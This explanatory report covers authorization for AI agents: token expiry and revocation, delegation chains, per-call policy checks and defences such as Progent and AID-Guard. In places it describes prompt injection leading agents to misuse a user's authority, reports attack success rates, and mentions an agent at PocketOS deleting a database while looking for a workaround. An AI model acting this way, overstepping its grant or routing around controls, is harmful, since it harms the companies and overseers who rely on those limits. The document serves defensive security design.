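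If the company takes half an hour to notice the theft, the ten-minute token expires before the alert goes out, so the alert prevents no calls. Alerts help most when an automatic system detects the theft or when the company causes the event itself, such as a dismissal. Faster alerts help much less if detection stays slow. If access outlasts a 30-minute delay in noticing, cutting the alert time from one minute to one second would prevent only 118 of the 3,720 calls.

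On the same assumptions, a thief could make up to 201,600 calls with Microsoft's 28-hour token if nobody noticed the theft. Even if somebody noticed at once, the thief could still make 1,800 calls if the alert took the full 15 minutes.

These figures assume that the thief can't renew the token. A thief who steals a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until somebody revokes the refresh token. The Drift theft lasted at least ten days, long enough for about 1.7 million calls at two a second. Shortening the last access token from 60 minutes to ten would have prevented at most 6,000 of them. Binding the refresh token to a key or noticing the theft sooner would help far more.

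The number of calls is also only a rough measure of harm. In the Drift case, a single query could return up to 10,000 support cases, so 120 calls could have exported 1.2 million. A single call deleted the PocketOS database. For requests like these, even an alert within a minute comes too late, so the company has to limit what each call can do. NIST's draft guidance recommends considering single-use tokens for high-risk applications.

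Intruders also use AI agents, which increases the pressure to act quickly. In December 2026, CISA called for faster containment of intrusions involving AI agents and for tighter access controls (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

### The price of checking more often

Short token lifetimes make every service more dependent on the authorization server. Suppose a company runs 10,000 programs, each with tokens for five services. Renewing these 50,000 tokens every hour takes about 14 requests a second, while renewing them every ten minutes takes about 83. Most identity providers can handle that load, but outages are a greater problem.

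Programs usually renew a token about halfway through its life. If the authorization server fails for 20 minutes, an agent with a 60-minute token has at least 30 minutes left and may not be affected. With ten-minute tokens, every agent stops within ten minutes. McKenna, whose company sells identity software, says an outage of Microsoft's identity service, Entra, lasted more than 12 hours in October 2025, and that engineers couldn't use Microsoft's portal to fix it because the portal depends on Entra. Longer tokens backed by alerts, as in Microsoft's design, are partly a response to this risk.

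An alert can be lost if the receiver is down when it arrives, or if the receiver acknowledges it and then crashes before acting on it. Transmitters can resend an alert if they get no acknowledgement, and receivers should store each alert before acknowledging it. When no alerts arrive, it may be that nothing has happened or that the connection has failed, so the framework lets a receiver request a test message to check the connection. For extra safety, a service could accept long-lived tokens only while these tests succeed, and otherwise reject any token more than ten minutes old.

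False alerts cause the opposite problem. Suppose a faulty update makes the device management system report all 10,000 laptops as non-compliant. If every service ends sessions automatically, the whole company is locked out, and logging in again doesn't help because the laptops still have the wrong status. A service could limit this by pausing automatic logouts when alerts arrive for more than, say, 5% of accounts within a minute, and asking an administrator to confirm. But a real attack on many accounts would also trigger the pause, giving the attacker extra time. For the payment service, blocking legitimate payments for a morning is probably less harmful than allowing a fraudulent payment run, but a hospital might decide differently about its patient records.

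Older applications may not benefit from any of this, because many check a token only at login and then rely on their own session, which can last all day. Such an application can keep accepting its own cookie after the identity provider has disabled the account and revoked the tokens. In the security newsletter *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, Wes (2026) therefore recommends measuring the time from the command to revoke access until the last important system refuses a request. Wes also describes a CISA test in which the testers turned a stolen refresh token into a new application credential, which still worked after the defenders had dealt with the affected user.

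A company can put a proxy in front of an old application to check tokens, receive alerts and cut the connection. Galluzzo and Regenscheid accept that some agencies will need such components, but warn that they add complexity and possible weaknesses. The proxy also has to be the only way to reach the application. If the old accounting system still accepts direct connections from the office network, a dismissed employee's agent may be able to keep working through one after the proxy has closed its session.

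## Passing authority from a person through a chain of agents

A short-lived, sender-constrained token is hard to misuse if stolen, but it doesn't necessarily show whom its holder is acting for. When the payment agent sends its order, the payment service needs to link that order to the accounts employee who authorised it. The usual solution is to record this link in the token and exchange the token for a new one whenever an agent passes work on.

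### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes two kinds of token an agent can receive. An impersonation token names only the employee, while a delegation token, which developers often call an on-behalf-of token, names both the employee and the agent.

Impersonation through a token is safer than giving the agent a password, because the authorization server can limit the token to one service, a few minutes or a single use. But the log still lists only the employee, and the payment service can't apply a rule such as "agents may not pay new suppliers", because it can't distinguish the agent's payments from the employee's.

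### One exchange and the token it produces

Suppose first that the invoice agent makes the payment itself. The exchange runs like this:

1. The employee logs in and starts the task. The authorization server gives the invoice agent a subject token, which represents the employee.
2. The agent sends the subject token back to the server with an actor token, which represents the agent. It asks for a new token that lets it create payments at the payment service.
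3. The server authenticates the agent, checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this employee. The subject token can include a `may_act` field that names the permitted agent.
4. The server issues the new token, and the agent presents it to the payment service.

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a format that usually carries a signature and that anyone can decode. Here the decoded token might contain:

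```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "accounts-employee",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1796397000
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the employee whose authority the agent is using, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The audience is the payment service, the scope is the permission, and the expiry time, written in seconds since 1970, is 15:10 UTC on 4 December 2026.

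If a developer does only the minimum, the agent sends no actor token and the exchange can only produce an impersonation token. Even if the agent sends an actor token, the server decides whether to record the actor.

The standard lets a company skip authenticating the agent in step 3, but then anyone who stole the employee's subject token could exchange it for tokens at other services. Agents should also limit what they request each time. For example, an agent may want to read from the invoice archive and write to the payment service. If it asks for `read` and `write` for both services in one request, it is asking for both permissions at each service.

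### Adding the second agent

Now suppose that the invoice agent hands the payment to the payment agent. It sends the task with a token whose audience is the payment agent. The payment agent exchanges this token, along with its own actor token, for one that the payment service accepts:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "accounts-employee",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
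    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1796397000
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and earlier actors are nested inside it. A third agent would add another layer.

The payment service can verify the server's signature, the employee, the current actor, the audience, the scope and the expiry time. But under the standard, it must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow the payment, so the entry for the invoice agent is only informational.

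This probably keeps services simple, since few could assess an agent three steps back in the chain. But suppose the security team discovers that someone has tampered with the invoice agent. A payment service that follows the standard can't use that agent's presence in the order's history as a reason to refuse the order. The authorization server has to refuse the token exchange instead, but that doesn't stop any token it has already issued.

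The service also can't check the history itself, because the invoice agent hasn't signed anything in the token. It has to trust that the authorization server recorded the handover correctly.

The nesting also doesn't narrow the authority. Jones and colleagues suggest using scopes to limit abuse, but they don't require each new token to permit less than the last. Both tokens above allow the agent to create payments, but neither contains a $5,000 limit, a supplier or an invoice number.

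### What the extensions add

Four additions to this basic exchange fill different gaps, and they are at very different stages.

| Extension | What it adds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Detailed limits, such as an amount | Published IETF standard since 2023 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Access to another application through the company's login system | IETF working group draft; the May version was due to expire on 22 November |
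| Transaction Tokens | Fixed details that accompany a request through internal programs | IETF working group draft with consensus; submission for approval planned for December |
| Model Context Protocol authorization | Rules for an agent's access to a tool server | Published outside the IETF, in wide use and still changing |

Rich Authorization Requests replace a short permission such as `payments:create` with a structured description. For the invoice, this could be:

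```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "invoice": "2207",
  "max_amount": "5000.00",
  "currency": "USD"
}]
```

The company defines what a `supplier_payment` contains, and an authorization server must refuse any type it doesn't recognise. The payment service can then reject an order for $9,000 even though the agent, employee and signature are all genuine. But each kind of action needs its own type, and defining one is much more work than naming a scope.

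The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, also known as Cross-App Access, is for an agent that needs data from another application. Suppose an outside software company hosts the contract archive, and employees log in to it through their own company's identity provider. Normally the employee would approve a direct connection between the two applications, which the identity provider never sees. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, route the request through the identity provider instead:

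1. The agent's application sends the identity provider proof of the employee's login and names the archive.
2. The identity provider checks the company's policy and signs a grant addressed to the archive's authorization server.
3. That server applies its own policy and issues an access token.

The employee sees no approval screen, and the company has one place to allow or refuse such connections. With the older method, a company might have to search each application's settings to find out what its staff had connected, as Drift's customers did. The draft's sample access token lasts 24 hours, however, while NIST's September guidance sets a maximum of one hour.

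The draft also does little to identify agents. An application may include an actor token in its request, but the draft has no rules for processing it. Parecki and colleagues warn that an application could combine a real employee's token with an unrelated actor and so overstate what that actor is allowed to do. They leave the problem to future extensions.

Transaction Tokens apply after a request reaches a service. The payment service may consist of several programs, such as a fraud check, a ledger and a connection to the bank. In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), the entry point exchanges the agent's access token for a signed token that describes this one transaction. In the example of an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, the token contains the customer, the action, the stock and the quantity, and lasts six minutes.

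Every program passes the same token on unchanged. If an intruder in the fraud check changes a $4,200 payment to $42,000, the ledger can compare the order with the signed details in the token and refuse the payment. As with DPoP proofs, programs can block replayed tokens by storing the identifiers of those already received, but this is difficult when several instances of a program run without shared records.

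Transaction tokens were not originally meant for agents. The April draft *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) adds an actor field for the agent and a principal field for whoever started the agent. Its May replacement, by Raut (2026), is an individual proposal that no working group has adopted.

The Model Context Protocol's first version had no authentication. Its current OAuth rules, which tie each token to one tool server, cover only the connection between the agent and that server. If the tool server must also reach Salesforce, it needs another credential. South reported in October 2025 that developers often wrote their own solutions for this step. A simple solution is to give the tool server its own key with broad access, which it uses for every user.

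### The confused deputy

A tool server with a powerful key can become a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory. The compiler kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user who had no access to those records asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

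In the accounts department, the equivalent would be a marketing employee who isn't allowed to make payments but asks the payment agent to make one. If the payment service checks only the agent's permissions, it pays. Delegation tokens can prevent this because they also name the person. The service should allow only

$$\text{allowed} = P_{\text{person}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap G,$$

where $P_{\text{person}}$ and $P_{\text{agent}}$ are the permissions of the person and the agent, and $G$ is what the grant covers. The marketing employee has no permission to pay, so the result is empty. But the token doesn't perform this calculation. The authorization server or the payment service has to do it, using up-to-date records of what each person may do.

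Prompt injection is harder to stop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted text causes an agent to misuse the user's authority. In the invoice case, all three sets would include a fraudulent payment below $5,000 to an approved supplier.

A grant for invoice 2207 alone would exclude the fraudulent one. But the employee asked the invoice agent to find out which invoice was due, so nobody could name it in the grant until the agent had read the invoices. Once the invoice agent has chosen, it can limit the payment agent to that invoice. This protects the company if the payment agent makes a mistake or reads something malicious, but not if the invoice agent chose the wrong invoice.

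### Narrowing a credential without contacting the issuer

With token exchange, the invoice agent must request a narrower token from the authorization server. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let the agent narrow a credential on its own. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Anyone with the key can calculate the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key.

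Suppose the payment service keeps a secret key $K$. The chain works like this:

1. The payment service creates a credential with the identifier "accounts payments 81", calculates $s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{identifier})$, and gives both to the accounting application.
2. The application adds the restriction $c_1$, "at most $5,000". It calculates $s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, c_1)$ and gives the invoice agent the identifier, $c_1$ and $s_1$, but not $s_0$.
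3. The invoice agent chooses a bill and adds $c_2$, "only invoice 2207". It calculates $s_2 = \text{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$ and gives the payment agent the identifier, both restrictions and $s_2$.
4. The payment agent presents all of this with its order. The payment service starts from $K$, recalculates the chain and compares the result with $s_2$. If they match, it checks the order against both restrictions.

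The payment agent can't remove "only invoice 2207" because it would have to present $s_1$, which it never received and can't calculate from $s_2$. Changing $5,000 to $9,000 would change every later code, so the comparison would fail. The agent could add a new restriction, "at most $9,000", but the order would still have to satisfy all the restrictions, including the original $5,000 limit.

The invoice agent still has $s_1$ and can use the wider credential, so the second restriction applies only to the payment agent. Macaroons also don't record who added a restriction, and they are bearer tokens unless one of the restrictions ties them to a key. A service has to refuse any credential with a restriction it doesn't recognize, since ignoring the restriction would widen the authority.

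Another weakness is that any service that checks these macaroons needs $K$, and could use it to create new ones. Biscuit, a newer open-source format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs a first block, which includes a fresh public key, and attaches the matching private key to the credential. A holder who adds restrictions signs a new block with that private key, then replaces the key with a fresh one. Later holders can't remove the new block, because they would need the private key that the previous holder used and did not pass on. Any service can check the whole chain with the issuer's public key, but can't use that key to create credentials.

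South recommends token exchange where one organisation manages everything, and Biscuit or macaroons for looser networks of agents. Token exchange keeps policy in one place and makes it easier to withdraw authority, but every handover has to wait for the server. The wait hardly matters for a single invoice payment, but it matters more for an agent that starts 40 helpers and discards them after ten seconds. The main objection to narrowing tokens offline, as Biscuit and macaroons allow, is that the issuer has no record of which narrower copies exist, so it can't easily recall them. As with an ordinary token, the payment service still has to record when somebody has used up a one-payment limit.

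### Competing designs for longer chains

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a January 2025 paper by Tobin South and seven co-authors, proposed one of the first complete designs for delegating authority to agents. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect with three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, the second describes the agent, and the third, a delegation token, refers to both and sets limits on the agent's authority. The paper also proposes translating plain-language instructions into access rules that people can inspect. The design works with companies' existing login systems and mainly covers a person authorising an agent.

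The paper South edited for the OpenID Foundation in October 2025 is broader and proposes no single protocol. It concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses several tools inside one company while the user waits, but less well when agents delegate to other agents, cross company boundaries or continue long after the user has left. South wants the service at the end of a chain to be able to verify every step back to the original user. RFC 8693 falls well short of this because its history of earlier actors is only informational.

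In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) object to relying on tokens at all. A token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, but circumstances change and agents may invent actions that nobody listed in advance. They instead treat each delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". The company stores these contracts in a graph that links the employee, the invoice agent and the payment agent. At each request, the decision point follows the links, checks the conditions, and allows the request only if both the contracts and the company's existing access rules permit it.

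Under this design, the company could change the invoice agent's limit at 14:00, and the new limit would apply to the next request. With tokens, the company might have to wait for the old ones to expire. The drawback is that the decision point has to consult the graph for every action, which makes the graph one more system that can fail. Ibrahim and Li measured the overhead on large synthetic permission models, but their results don't show whether a real company could keep such a graph accurate.

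Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and divided authority into five layers: the user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent, and neither of the tokens above has a field for it. The operator belongs in the chain because it may prohibit something that the user would be allowed to request. The review also separates the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where the agent's information came from. In a prompt injection, the second record is more useful because the first looks normal.

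Several recent proposals aim to fix the token itself. In March 2026, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a `delegation_chain` field with cryptographic evidence of each handover. In April, McGuinness (2026) pointed out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent actors in different types of token. His draft separates the registered application, the person who authorised the action and the actor carrying it out, which services easily confuse. In June, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defined six profiles, some of which disclose only part of the chain.

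These are individual drafts, and any of them could be abandoned. If every service trusts the same authorization server, a company can probably combine token exchange with Rich Authorization Requests instead. A separately verifiable chain is more useful when that server might be compromised or when the service belongs to another organization.

### Several users behind one agent

A token has one subject, but a team may share one agent. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, so it could reveal them to everybody in the channel. The access check passes because the officer is allowed to see the data, even though the other readers are not.

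One remedy is to let the agent use only what everyone in the channel may see. Suppose the finance director can read 1,000 contracts, the accounts employee 400 of them, and a trainee 50. The agent could then read at most 50, so adding the trainee to the channel would make the agent much less useful to the other two. A company could instead run a separate task for each person and send the answers privately, but the team would then no longer share an agent. South notes that detailed access rules can help but are complex to set up, and that no popular protocol supports shared agents.

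Payments are a little easier because each one can have its own token. If two employees ask the invoice agent to pay one bill each, the agent should make two payments under two grants. The company still has to stop the agent from using the first employee's token for the second employee's bill, because the agent's memory may contain both tokens.

### Crossing a company boundary

Suppose the payment agent has to confirm a delivery in the supplier's own system before it pays. The supplier doesn't accept tokens from the company's authorization server. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe a way across:

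1. The agent finds the address of the supplier's authorization server.
2. It exchanges its token at its own company's server for a signed grant addressed to the supplier's server. In their example, the grant lasts 60 seconds.
3. It presents the grant to the supplier's server, which checks the signature using the company's public key.
4. The supplier's server issues its own access token, and the agent uses that to look up the delivery.

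The agent repeats these steps at each further boundary. This specification is the most mature of the new ones for agents that work across companies. The IETF lists many implementations, including one in Keycloak 26.5, and the text is in the final queue before publication.

It works only if the two companies have agreed to trust each other's servers, so it doesn't help an agent that has just found a new supplier. The supplier's server also needs a way to recognise the accounts employee, because it must refuse the request if it can't identify the subject. The company's server may add, remove or change details in the grant. It might reasonably leave out the names of its internal agents for privacy, but then the supplier can't tell which agent is asking.

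In longer chains, a service may also want fresh proof from a user who is no longer available. McGuinness (2026) proposes a short-lived token for this case in *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The token carries evidence of the earlier delegation, so the next server can issue a grant without another login. It is mainly meant for applications that share an identity provider, so it again does not cover the unfamiliar supplier.

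### Work that starts without a user

Token exchange requires a subject token, and an agent that starts its invoice review at midnight may not have one from an employee's recent login. The company can store a long-lasting grant from the employee, let the agent act under its own authority, or let a scheduling program name an employee.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow an internal program to start a transaction for itself or to impersonate a user it selects. The program can name that user in unsigned data, as long as it authenticates itself and the token server's policy permits the request. The resulting token has a valid signature and contains the user's name, but it shows only that an approved program chose that name, not that the user knew about the transaction.

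Specialists disagree about whether an agent should ever act without authority from a person. Ibrahim and Li require every agent to have a delegation from a user. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* permits an autonomous agent to leave the principal field empty. This seems better than filling the field with a misleading name. If the company decided that the review should run every night, naming the employee who set up the schedule would mislead readers of the record, especially after that employee has changed jobs.

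South describes a related case in which an agent spends days or weeks setting up accounts and equipment for a new employee. The agent needs a lasting identity of its own because no login session continues that long. But that identity is a valuable target for attackers, since it works in several systems and nobody is watching it most of the time.

An agent with its own authority can also become a confused deputy more easily. Suppose the midnight agent pays any valid-looking invoice under $5,000 that it finds in a shared folder. Anyone who can save a file there can then cause a payment, even if the company never authorized them to make one.

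## Deciding each action when it is requested

The payment agent's order includes a supplier, an amount and an invoice, details that usually aren't available to the authorization server when it issues the token. The company can make a better-informed decision about that payment by checking the order itself. Zero trust allows such per-request checks but doesn't always require them.

### The path of one payment order

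With a gateway in front of the payment service, the order travels like this:

1. The payment agent's model produces a tool call, which consists of a tool's name, `create_payment`, and its arguments: $4,200 to supplier 118 for invoice 2207.
2. The gateway, acting as the enforcement point, holds the call, authenticates the agent and validates its token.
3. It gathers the facts that the company's rules depend on and sends them to the decision point.
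4. The decision point applies the rules and answers yes or no.
5. The gateway forwards the order to the payment service, or refuses it and returns an error that the agent can read.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3, because the facts come from several places:

| Input | In the invoice case | Where the gateway can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The accounts employee | The token's subject |
| Agent | The payment agent, working for the invoice agent | The token's actor field and the agent's certificate |
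| Grant | One payment, up to $5,000, to an approved supplier | The token's detailed limits, or a database of grants |
| Action | Create a payment | The tool call |
| Arguments | $4,200, invoice 2207 | The tool call |
| Resource | Supplier 118 and its bank account | The company's supplier register |
| Device state | The agent's server has passed attestation | The attestation service |
| History | No earlier payment under this grant | A shared record of payments |

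The agent chooses the action and the arguments, and a misled agent may choose badly. The gateway should therefore take every other input from a source the agent can't alter.

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, standardise the messages in steps 3 and 4. The specification is better known as AuthZEN, after the OpenID Foundation working group that wrote it. The foundation's members approved it by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to Jordan (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*. The gateway's question might look like this:

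```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "agent",
    "id": "payment-agent",
    "properties": { "acting_for": "accounts-employee" }
  },
  "action": {
    "name": "create_payment",
    "properties": { "amount": "4200.00", "invoice": "2207" }
  },
  "resource": { "type": "supplier", "id": "118" },
  "context": { "grant": "accounts-81", "host_attested": true }
}
```

The answer can be as short as `{"decision": true}`. It may also include a reason, or a request for step-up authentication.

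A company can use this interface to replace its decision point without rewriting every gateway. But the standard covers only the messages, not the language the rules are written in, so two decision points can return different decisions for the same request. Each request also has only one subject, with no standard field for the person behind an agent. The `acting_for` field above was invented for the example, and a decision point that doesn't look for it will check only the agent's permissions, which is how a confused deputy arises.

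AuthZEN also does not specify how a decision point keeps track of past events. A gateway can send several questions in one message, but the decision point treats them as independent. Unless it keeps its own count, it could therefore approve two payments in the same message when the grant allows only one.

Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0* adapts an earlier draft of the interface for use by the Dutch government.

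### Roles, attributes and graphs

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs. If a company gives the role "accounts payer" permission to create payments, everyone with that role can create them. Such rules are easy to read, but the role doesn't limit how much someone can pay or which invoices they can pay, and creating a role for each invoice would be impractical.

Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request using facts about the requester, the action, the resource and the circumstances. A rule might allow a payment if the amount is at most $5,000, the register lists the supplier as approved, and the agent's server has passed attestation. This suits agents because the arguments of a call matter as much as who makes it. However, finding out who can pay supplier 118 may mean testing the rule against every principal. An outdated attribute can also lead to a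 wrong decision.

NIST's Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) stores the rules as a graph. Suppose the payment agent belongs to the group "payment agents", supplier 118 belongs to "approved suppliers", and an administrator has linked the two groups with the operation "pay". The decision point follows the links from the agent to its group, then to the suppliers' group and supplier 118, and allows the payment. If the supplier also falls under another policy, such as one on sanctions, the graph must also contain a path that permits the payment under that policy.

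Removing supplier 118 from the group affects the next decision, and an auditor can follow the links backwards to list everyone who can pay that supplier. NGAC can also change the graph after an event, for example by cutting the agent's link once it has paid. An amount fits the graph less naturally because it is a number in the request, not a node. For the invoice case, a company would probably want a graph to determine who may pay whom, and attributes to check the amount and the state of the server.

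### How a valid token loses its limits

A valid signature on a token can't restore a limit that the authorization server left out.

Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, gives the example of a user who lets an assistant send one summary to Alice. The system records this policy correctly but issues a token that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly accepts the token, and would also accept it for a message to Bob.

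They state the condition that such a system breaks:

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

- $P$ is the policy that the user approved: "send this summary to Alice".
- $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and checks that the system builds from the policy, which here means the mail token and the mail service's check.
- $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is everything those controls would allow to happen, including a message to Bob.
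- $\alpha$ translates these effects into the policy's terms. For example, it turns "a message to this address with this attachment" into "the summary goes to Bob".
- $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects that the policy permits. It contains only the summary going to Alice.
- $\subseteq$ means that everything on the left must also be on the right.

The message to Bob is on the left but not on the right, so the system fails even if the assistant never writes to Bob. The condition is about what the controls would allow, so a log of good behaviour can't prove that a system meets it.

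In the invoice case, a token with only the scope `payments:create` fails in the same way. The company could add the limits to the token with Rich Authorization Requests, or keep the broad token and have the gateway enforce the limits before an order reaches the service.

Meeting the condition shows that the controls are safe but not that they are useful, since a system that blocks everything also meets it. Software can check the condition only if the policy and the tools' effects are written in a sufficiently simple formal language, the translation $\alpha$ never misses an effect, and no effect can happen outside the controls. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an "effect contract" that lists the data it may read or send and the changes it may make. Somebody has to keep these contracts up to date, because a tool could start forwarding invoices to an outside service without any change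 to its name or arguments.

### Two agents, one payment

Limits can also fail when every token is correct. Suppose the employee's grant covers one payment, and the invoice agent splits the work between two payment agents, each with a token for one payment. Both agents obey their own limits, but the company makes two payments. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

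Looking up the number of earlier payments before each new one isn't enough. If both agents' orders arrive together, the gateway may read "none so far" twice and approve both. It has to check the limit and reserve the payment in one indivisible, or atomic, step. In a database, this could be a single command:

```sql
UPDATE grants
SET reserved = reserved + 1
WHERE id = 'accounts-81'
  AND paid + reserved < payment_limit;
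```

The limit is 1, and both counts start at 0. The database handles one agent's order first. Since $0 + 0 < 1$, it raises `reserved` to 1, and the gateway forwards the order. For the other agent's order, $0 + 1 < 1$ is false, so the command changes nothing and the gateway refuses it. Once the bank confirms the payment, the system moves it from `reserved` to `paid`. If the bank rejects the payment, the system releases the reservation.

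If the bank doesn't answer, the payment may still have gone through. Releasing the reserved allowance could lead to a double payment, while keeping it reserved could hold up a legitimate one. Zhou and Zhang favour treating the allowance as possibly spent until the service reports the outcome.

After a timeout, a conventional program repeats the request with the same identifier so that the bank can recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead make a new plan, such as splitting the $4,200 into two payments or trying another payment tool. These requests have new identifiers, so the bank cannot recognise them as duplicates. The reservation still stops them, provided every payment tool uses the same record.

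### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule can allow `create_payment` when the supplier is 118 and the amount is at most $5,000. Progent tests rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

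By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason for the refusal and a suggestion to try another tool or other arguments, which helps it recover from a mistake. At PocketOS, however, the agent caused the damage by looking for a workaround, so the rules also have to cover the alternatives an agent might try.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they would, the change needs approval, for example when it adds a tool for editing bank details. Other changes take effect automatically, such as limiting payments to supplier 118 once the agent discovers that the bill comes from that supplier. In the researchers'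 tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

### Checking again at the moment of payment

The facts behind a decision can change before the payment happens, or somebody may alter the order on its way. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, describe a system that keeps checking until it knows the outcome. For the invoice payment, it would work like this:

1. The user approves an exact list of actions, including their arguments.
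2. When the agent proposes the payment, the system matches it to that approval, reserves one use and issues a permission that works once.
3. A separate component, which holds the payment provider's credentials, claims the permission. The agent never has the credentials.
4. Just before submitting the order, this component checks that it is still exactly the approved one, and that the provider's records haven't changed in a way that matters.
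5. If the provider's answer gets lost, the reservation stays in place. The system allows a replacement only after the provider confirms that the original payment didn't happen and that it will reject the original if it arrives late.

The researchers tested this in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled an existing payment, refused a later attempt to complete it, and then accepted one replacement. Step 5 depends on the provider supporting this kind of process. If a provider can't cancel a payment or report its final status, the reservation stays locked until a person settles the matter.

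### Authority that depends on evidence

A company normally has some reason to trust an agent with a given limit. It might have tested the invoice agent with a particular model on bills from its existing suppliers. If the model changes, the test report is still genuine but no longer describes the running agent.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes this part of the decision. A piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

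$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e,X_t),$$

where $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The evidence that counts supports claims about the agent, such as "this agent trades safely on its own". The company's policy then turns those claims into a current limit, which can never exceed a ceiling set in advance.

Shajari's prototype controls a simulated trading agent. The agent's ceiling was $30,000 an order, and the policy allowed $10,000 based on tests in normal markets. When the simulated market moved into unfamiliar conditions, the system cut the limit to $1,000 and withdrew live trading, so the agent could only propose simulated orders for human approval. The system restored the agent's authority when the market returned to normal. Changing the colours of a dashboard did not affect that authority.

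With the same loss of evidence, a more tolerant policy still allowed live trading with a $5,000 limit. The method therefore applies a judgement that somebody in the company has already made about how much authority is safe.

Each time the agent's authority changes, the system increases a counter called the authority epoch. In one test, an order approved under epoch 1 reached the gateway after the counter had moved to 2, and the gateway refused to pass it to the simulated broker. If the authority changes just after the gateway's check, an outdated order could still go through unless the broker also checks the counter as it accepts the order.

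### Security gained, tasks lost and delay added

The evidence for these three systems is very uneven.

| System | Successful attacks, without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | 39.9% and 1.0% on one benchmark; 70.3% and 3.9% on another | About the same | No figure |
| AID-Guard, by Tong and colleagues | 44 of 44 and 0 of 44, with the attacker controlling the agent | 41 and 20 of 48 with one model; 42 and 25 of 48 with another | Median rises from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds |
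| Assurance-conditioned authorization, by Shajari | Not measured | Not measured | About 3.6 millionths of a second to recalculate authority, without network or storage |

In Progent's tests, the user approved every proposed expansion of the rules, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the 1.0% mainly reflects how well the language model wrote the rules. With the initial rules alone, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, and with careful human review, none did. Progent also makes less difference with newer models. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without it and 0.5% with it. The researchers left out two attacks that steer an agent from one legitimate hotel to another, which rules like these can't stop.

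AID-Guard causes a severe loss of tasks, especially given that the approved actions came from the benchmark's own answer key. With AID-Guard, the agent failed 51 ordinary tasks, including 13 that it also failed without protection. In 33 of the other 38, the agent picked an approved tool but used arguments that didn't match the approved ones. A differently worded payment reference would presumably be enough to cause a mismatch.

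A separate comparison tested a looser form of approval that accepted a range of arguments and allowed up to three uses. It raised completed tasks from 12 to 22 of 48 with one model and from 17 to 26 with the other. None of the 864 attack attempts across the strict and looser forms succeeded.

Whether this strictness is worthwhile depends on the attacker. One unprotected model carried out only 1 of 144 ordinary prompt injection attacks. Simply marking outside text as untrusted stopped that one, and the model still completed 41 of 48 tasks. The researchers then told a model to carry out 44 attacks, as if an attacker had taken it over. Marking the text let 29 through, Progent let 14 through, and AID-Guard stopped them all. AID-Guard's own developers ran these comparisons, but the results suggest using such strict checks mainly for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

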